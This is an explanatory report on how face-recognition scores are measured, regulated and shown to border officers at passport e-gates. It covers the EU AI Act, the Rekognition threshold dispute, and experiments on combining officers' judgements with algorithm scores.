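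1. Keep the passport photos of the last ten travellers temporarily, without their names.
2. Compare the next traveller's live image with all ten. Because these are different people, each comparison is a mismatch pair.
3. Compare the same live image with the traveller's own passport photo, which normally gives a match pair.
4. Save the scores, add the new passport photo to the list, and delete the oldest photo and the live image.

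The technical guidelines recommend at least 30,000 mismatch comparisons to measure a false match rate of 0.1%. At ten comparisons per traveller, that takes about 3,000 travellers. If the true rate is 0.1%, the test should produce around 30 false matches. Fewer comparisons would leave the estimate too dependent on chance.

This procedure would also give an agency much of what it needs to explain a score. The agency could use the two sets of scores to calculate the likelihood ratio for each score range at that airport, with its own cameras and travellers. The guidelines separately recommend logging each check's best score, its threshold and the quality of the best image, so the information could exist even where officers see only a label.

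The mismatch pairs would still be easier to judge than lookalike impostors, though perhaps harder than random pairs, since people in the same queue may share a nationality or family. The procedure also needs a check for travellers who try the gate twice. Otherwise, the software might compare a traveller with her own earlier photo and count a correct match as a false one.

The guidelines advise agencies not to rely only on the supplier's standard configuration or performance figures. They recommend monitoring error rates continuously or at least periodically, for example once a year, and adjusting the settings if necessary.

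### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) applies its main requirements to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions supplied with them must describe their accuracy, known limits and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people.

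Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly and to disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Neither article requires or forbids a confidence score, but if they applied to a passport gate, they would affect how an agency could show one. Showing "63% similar" with no threshold or error rates would be hard to reconcile with a duty to make the output interpretable. A warning about automation bias would not be enough to prevent it, since students in Fysh and Bindemann's first experiment followed labels they had been told to ignore.

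But the articles probably don't apply to an ordinary passport gate. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, has two relevant entries. The biometrics entry covers remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The border control entry covers systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying" people, "with the exception of the verification of travel documents".

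The first exclusion clearly describes one-to-one face verification. The second is less clear, because "verification of travel documents" could mean only checking that a passport is genuine, or also checking that it belongs to the person carrying it. Even if it means only the former, a one-to-one check arguably doesn't "identify" people, because it only confirms the identity they claim.

Under the Schengen Borders Code, a self-service machine that registers visitors for the Entry/Exit System may have to search existing records to identify them, as well as compare them with their passports. The search seems much closer than the passport comparison to the border-control entry in Annex III. An agency could therefore have one machine that performs both an excluded check and a high-risk one.

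The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave AI components of the EU's large border databases until the end of 2030 to comply if they were in service before August 2027.

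Other laws already require a person to be involved. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights says that EU data protection law prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing, and that the Schengen Borders Code requires a guard to supervise self-service systems and e-gates. These rules make the officer responsible for the decision but don't specify which confidence score, if any, she should see.

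### Standards for the score itself

Technical standards cover the calculation of scores more than their display. ISO/IEC 2382-37, the international vocabulary for biometrics, defines similarity and dissimilarity scores as results of a comparison but doesn't give them a common scale.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has also written specifications for automated gates. The published summary of CEN (2025) mentions "score-driven approaches" alongside the choice and evaluation of algorithms, which suggests that the specification is about selecting software rather than what an officer sees. An earlier specification, *Personal identification* (CEN, 2014), covers the use of face, fingerprint and iris recognition at these gates.

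The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets specifications for the quality, resolution and use of facial images in the Entry/Exit System. Better images make scores more reliable, but they don't show an officer what a particular score means.

In practice, agencies and their suppliers largely decide how to present match results to officers. Two agencies could both follow the Frontex guidelines even if one showed "match" and the other showed "match, 63%" without explaining the percentage.

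### When 80% meant different things

A dispute in the United States shows what can happen when the supplier and the user understand a percentage differently. It involved a database search, not one-to-one verification. In July 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, by Jacob Snow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), described a test of Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition. The ACLU compared photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, using Amazon's default confidence threshold of 80%. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested.

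Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong confidence threshold. In *Thoughts On Machine Learning Accuracy* (2018), Matt Wood of Amazon wrote that 80% suited general uses, such as recognising celebrities on social media, but that the company recommended 99% for law enforcement. He reported that Amazon had repeated the search with more than 850,000 faces and found no false matches at 99%.

Both sides had a point. A higher threshold does reduce false matches, but 80% was the default, and a police officer can't tell from the number that it is suitable for celebrities but not for suspects. "80% confidence" sounds like a four-in-five chance that the match is right, but every match reported in the ACLU's test was wrong.

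Amazon's terminology made that reading more likely. In its technical documentation, Amazon calls the number "similarity" but describes it as confidence in the match, though users need to distinguish the two. Some users also didn't apply the recommended setting. In January 2019, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition to look for suspects, told Gizmodo that it didn't set or use a confidence threshold.

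Much of the result is due to the size of the search. Checking 535 members against 25,000 photos takes about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 wrongly matched members matched only one photo, the software made one false match in roughly 480,000 comparisons. Even so, about 5% of the members were wrongly matched.

A passport gate makes only one such comparison per attempt. By these figures, the 80% setting that was too loose for searching arrest photos would have been far stricter than Frontex's limit of one false match in 1,000 requires, at least for impostors who don't resemble the passport holder.

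## Alternatives to showing a bare score

An officer who sees a score has to decide how much weight to give it, and people in the face-matching experiments did this poorly. An agency can spare her that decision by using a formula to combine the score with her own rating, or by having the gate use the score to select which travellers she checks. The agency can also withhold the score until she has given her own answer, or explain on the screen what produced it.

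### Averaging two independent ratings

One alternative is to have an officer rate, without seeing the system's output, how sure she is that two faces match. A computer then averages her rating with the system's score. Ng traces the idea to research from 2007, but later studies build mainly on *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018). In that paper, Phillips, Yates and colleagues found that averaging one forensic examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. David White, one of the researchers, writes in UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* that an examiner and the leading algorithm together reached perfect accuracy, but the test had only 20 pairs, too few to measure rare errors.

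The two judgements have to be on the same scale before anyone can average them. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, people rated each pair from 1 (sure the faces show the same person) to 5 (sure they show different people). The machine produced a dissimilarity score, s, which the researchers stretched to fit the same range:

rescaled score = 1 + 4 × (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

In a made-up example, the machine's scores run from 0.10 to 0.90, and an agency treats any average above 3 as a mismatch.

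| Pair | Machine's score | Rescaled score | Officer's rating | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.25 | Mismatch |
| B | 0.14 | 1.2 | 4 | 2.60 | Match |

The officer has the same doubts about both pairs. Her doubts determine the result for pair A, where the machine's evidence is moderate, but not for pair B, where it is strong. The formula weighs her doubts against the machine's evidence, which people find hard to do themselves.

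The result depends on the most extreme scores in the set. If one unusual pair scored 1.70, pair A's rescaled score would fall to 1.75 and its average to 2.88, changing the result from a mismatch to a match. An agency would have to fix the range in advance.

In an extra analysis of Experiment 1, Ng took the 32 people who had worked without labels and averaged their ratings with the algorithm's scores. This raised their mean area under the curve (AUC) from 0.70 to 0.86. People who saw labels reached only 0.73 with perfect labels and 0.74 with flawed ones. But the algorithm alone was more accurate than any of these, including the averaged ratings.

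Averaging a person's judgments with a machine's scores tends to beat the machine alone when the person is not much less accurate than the machine. *Unlocking the power of partnership* combined a 2015 algorithm with each of 73 people, who had judged 84 pairs of faces. The machine alone had an AUC, a measure of accuracy, of 0.947, and the combinations had a mean AUC of 0.962. But for 18 of the 73 people, the combination was worse than the machine alone. Averaging tended to help when the person's AUC was no more than 0.092 below the machine's. When the researchers combined only those people's judgments with the machine's scores and used the machine alone in the remaining cases, the mean AUC rose to 0.969.

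The pattern was similar in the 20-pair test from 2018, which 184 people had taken. Averaging each person's responses with the machine's gave a mean AUC of 0.944, below the machine's own 0.958. Leaving out people whose AUC was more than 0.188 below the machine's raised the mean to 0.975. The researchers chose both cut-offs to give the best results on these data, so a new group would probably gain less.

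A little signal detection theory explains why weak partners do harm. If the two ratings have equal amounts of random error, and the errors are independent, then

d′ of the average = (d′ of the person + d′ of the system) / √2

Averaging a person's judgements with the system's beats the system alone only if the person's d′ is more than about 41% of the system's. Carragher and Hancock's unaided participants had a d′ of 1.63, which is 41% of their simulated system's 3.96. An equal average would therefore have a d′ of about 3.95, no better than the system alone. Giving the system more weight would help, but even ideal weights would raise d′ only to the 4.28 calculated earlier. Current border software may outperform officers by more than the simulated system outperformed these participants.

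The best results come from combining human experts with face-recognition networks. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) used 20 face pairs from an international test for forensic laboratories. Examiners had a mean AUC of 0.91, and ten publicly available networks had 0.88. Groups of two or three that mixed human experts with networks reached between 0.92 and 0.99. The researchers attribute the gain to differences in how people and networks judge similarity.

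How people use the rating scale matters as well as how accurate they are. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole scale, while super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces, favoured highly confident ratings. In the test by Towler and colleagues, nearly a third of super-recognisers' errors were confident "same person" answers, an error examiners never made. A confident error shifts an average more than a hesitant one. For example, an impostor might receive a rescaled machine score of 4.2. If an officer wrongly rates the pair 2, the average is 3.1, which is still a mismatch. If she rates it 1, the average is 2.6 and the impostor is accepted.

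At a border, an agency would need to test its officers regularly to know whose ratings to include. It would also have to settle who makes the final decision. In the EU, the rules make a guard responsible for it, so the average could only be advice, and guards might overrule it as people in the experiments overruled correct labels.

### Sending only the doubtful pairs to a person

Gates already send travellers they refuse to an officer. They could instead send everyone whose score is close to the threshold, on either side, and decide the rest automatically. This would stop officers from overruling the system on clear cases, where people made most of their errors in the experiments with accurate systems.

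Take 100,000 travellers, 100 of them impostors, and a threshold of 0.60. The scores below are invented.

| Similarity score | Genuine travellers | Impostors | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.70 | 97,900 | 4 | Gate admits |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 1,200 | 6 | Officer decides |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 600 | 20 | Officer decides |
| Below 0.50 | 200 | 70 | Gate refuses |

The officer sees 1,826 people, and the outcome depends on how often she is right about them:

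| Who decides the middle cases | Genuine travellers refused | Impostors admitted |
|---|---|---|
| System, at 0.60 | 800 | 10 |
| Officer who is right 90% of the time | 380 | 7 |
| Officer who is right 80% of the time | 560 | 9 |
| Officer who is right 60% of the time | 920 | 14 |

An officer who is right 80% of the time improves both figures slightly, and one who is right 60% of the time makes both worse. Officers can't catch the four impostors who scored above 0.70 because they never see them. Relatives and other lookalikes tend to cause these high-scoring errors. Widening the band to include them would also send officers many more genuine travellers, and people find high-scoring impostors especially hard to spot.

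Knoche and Rigoll (2023), in *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases*, tested a version of referral on real photographs. Sixty people made nearly 10,000 judgements, mostly about pairs on which three algorithms were unsure, and rated their own certainty. They didn't see the algorithms' answers. The researchers then applied a rule to each pair, with certainty on a scale from 0% to 100%:

1. If the algorithm's certainty is at least 37%, accept its decision.
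2. Otherwise, use the person's answer if their certainty is above 11% and at least five points higher than the algorithm's.
3. If the person isn't certain enough, keep the algorithm's decision.

Across the three algorithms and four sets of 6,000 pairs, accuracy rose by 0 to 2.35 percentage points. The largest gain, from 73.5% to 75.9%, was for an algorithm that performed poorly on masked faces. In that case, the rule used 1,871 human decisions to get about 141 more pairs right, or one for every 13 decisions. In another case, it used 187 human decisions and accuracy did not improve.

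The gains were small because the pairs that were hard for the algorithms were also hard for people. Both became less accurate as the algorithms' certainty fell, and people did better than the algorithms only when that certainty was below 10%. Even that advantage may be overstated, because the researchers acknowledge that some of the faces may have been familiar to participants.

Impostors may be a more promising case. Towler and colleagues found that human and network similarity ratings were positively correlated for match pairs (0.27 on average) but negatively correlated for mismatch pairs (−0.19), so two different people whom the networks rated as more alike tended to look less alike to human judges. Carragher and Hancock's results were consistent with this. But Towler and colleagues' test had only seven mismatch pairs, too few to establish how often an officer would detect an impostor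 whom the gate had nearly accepted.

Blur is a poor reason to refer a pair of photographs to a person. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) measured how well people match faces at different resolutions. They were right 50.7% of the time when the pupils were ten pixels apart in the image, and 35.9% of the time when they were five pixels apart. Their confidence was still 77% at ten pixels and 70.7% at five. Accepting the person's answer whenever she is more confident than the machine would therefore let through many wrong answers. If the blurred photograph was taken at the gate, taking another would help more than asking an officer to judge it.

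### Answering before seeing the output

An officer who has to give her own answer before seeing the system's can't simply copy it, and she will notice when the two disagree. Many of the experiments in earlier sections used this order, including those by Mueller and colleagues and Hua and colleagues. But all the participants in these experiments answered first, so the results can't show whether the order made a difference.

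An honours thesis from the University of Adelaide, *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), compared answering before seeing the system's label with answering only afterwards. Seventy-four people judged each pair of faces on their own, then saw a label from a system that was right 95% of the time, and answered again. The comparison group was 74 people from an earlier study, who saw the same kind of label before giving their only answer. The thesis predicted that people who answered first would be more reluctant to change their minds, and so would gain less from the system overall but catch more of its errors.

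Neither prediction held. Accuracy rose by a similar amount in both groups. When the label was wrong, people who answered first were right 64.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the others. The thesis didn't test this difference statistically, and it could easily be due to chance, since each person saw only a few wrong labels. People also weren't assigned to the two groups at random.

After seeing the label, people changed their answer to agree with the system on 10.0% of pairs and to disagree with it on only 0.5%. The published figures imply that, on the wrongly labelled pairs, people were right about 78% of the time before seeing the label. They then changed nearly one in five of those correct answers to wrong ones.

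Answering first didn't make people stick firmly to their confidence ratings either. In the thesis's second experiment, 56 students rated each answer as a guess, probable or definite before seeing the label. When the label was wrong, they moved towards it after 47% of guesses and 43% of definite answers. Many of these shifts were probably small, such as from "definitely different" to "probably different". The system was right on 92% of pairs, so it was reasonable to lose some confidence after a disagreement, but the students had little sign of which disagreements should worry them.

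*The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* gives no evidence that having officers judge the faces before they see the system's result reduces overreliance. The clearest benefit of this order is that it leaves a record of each officer's independent judgement. An agency could use that record to measure how accurate each officer is alone and how often she abandons a correct answer. It could also use her first rating in an average.

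This method requires a second response for each traveller. It is also difficult to use at e-gates, because an officer who receives a traveller from the gate already knows that the system refused him, so her first answer isn't independent. Referring travellers who scored just above the threshold as well as those just below it would hide the system's decision from her.

### Explaining where the score came from

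The simplest way to explain a score is to give the threshold for declaring a match. Participants in the follow-up by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues knew the threshold, but that experiment couldn't show whether knowing it helped.

A system could replace the number with a phrase such as "strong support for a match", "weak support for a match" or "inconclusive", each covering a range of scores. Forensic examiners already report their conclusions this way. In the test by Towler and colleagues, examiners answered "inconclusive" 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for super-recognisers, and did so more often on pairs that super-recognisers were likely to get wrong. Seeing "inconclusive" gives an officer a reason to ask for other evidence, which a score of 63% doesn't.

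That result describes experts' own use of such words, so it doesn't show how officers respond when a machine displays them. The closest test of graded messages is Zhou's baggage-screening experiment, in which "Warning" and "Possible safe" gave no overall advantage. Changing the format may not help much either. Ng cites a 2021 study by Ingram and colleagues that found no difference in performance between several ways of presenting a classifier's confidence.

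The case for warning people about image quality is stronger. Participants in *Peepers & Pixels* remained confident about faces they couldn't match, so a message such as "image too small to compare" would tell them something they hadn't noticed. The study didn't test such a warning, though. Huber and colleagues' measure of unstable scores could trigger one, but they tested it only on algorithms.

A map of the face is the most detailed explanation. Knoche and Rigoll, in their earlier paper, make one by covering a small square of each photograph and measuring how the distance between the two faces changes. They move the square across the whole face, using squares of three sizes, and combine the results. The map colours a part green if covering it increases the distance, which means that part was making the faces look alike, and red if covering it reduces the distance, which means it was making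 them look different.

To check the maps, the researchers copied part of one person's face, such as the eyes, into a photograph of someone else. The maps marked the copied area as similar and the rest as dissimilar, although the effect was weaker when they copied one eye and the mouth. This suggests that the maps reflect something real about the comparison. But they also depend on the researchers' choices, such as the size of the square, which strongly affected the result. Three ways of calculating the maps gave different results for the same pair of faces, and the researchers found two of them difficult to interpret.

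These checks used algorithms and example photographs. Knoche and Rigoll later listed how such maps affect users as a question for future work. The question matters because a map could easily make an officer too trusting. If an impostor uses his brother's passport, the map may correctly show green around the eyes and nose, where the brothers look alike, even though the decision to accept him is wrong.

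Evidence from other displays gives this worry some support. Kokje and colleagues found that adding a score to the label made people more certain without helping them reject wrong labels. Ng also describes a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people who had seen an automated aid make mistakes distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, which is useful when that trust is warranted. Neither study tested an explanation of a particular face match, so it is uncertain whether a map would reduce overreliance or increase it.

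Towler and colleagues argue that explanations can help people catch a system's errors only if people and the system make different errors. Suppose the software wrongly matches two faces, and an officer learns that it relied on the shape of the nose. She can reject the match if she sees that the noses differ. If they look the same to her too, the explanation gives her another reason to accept it.
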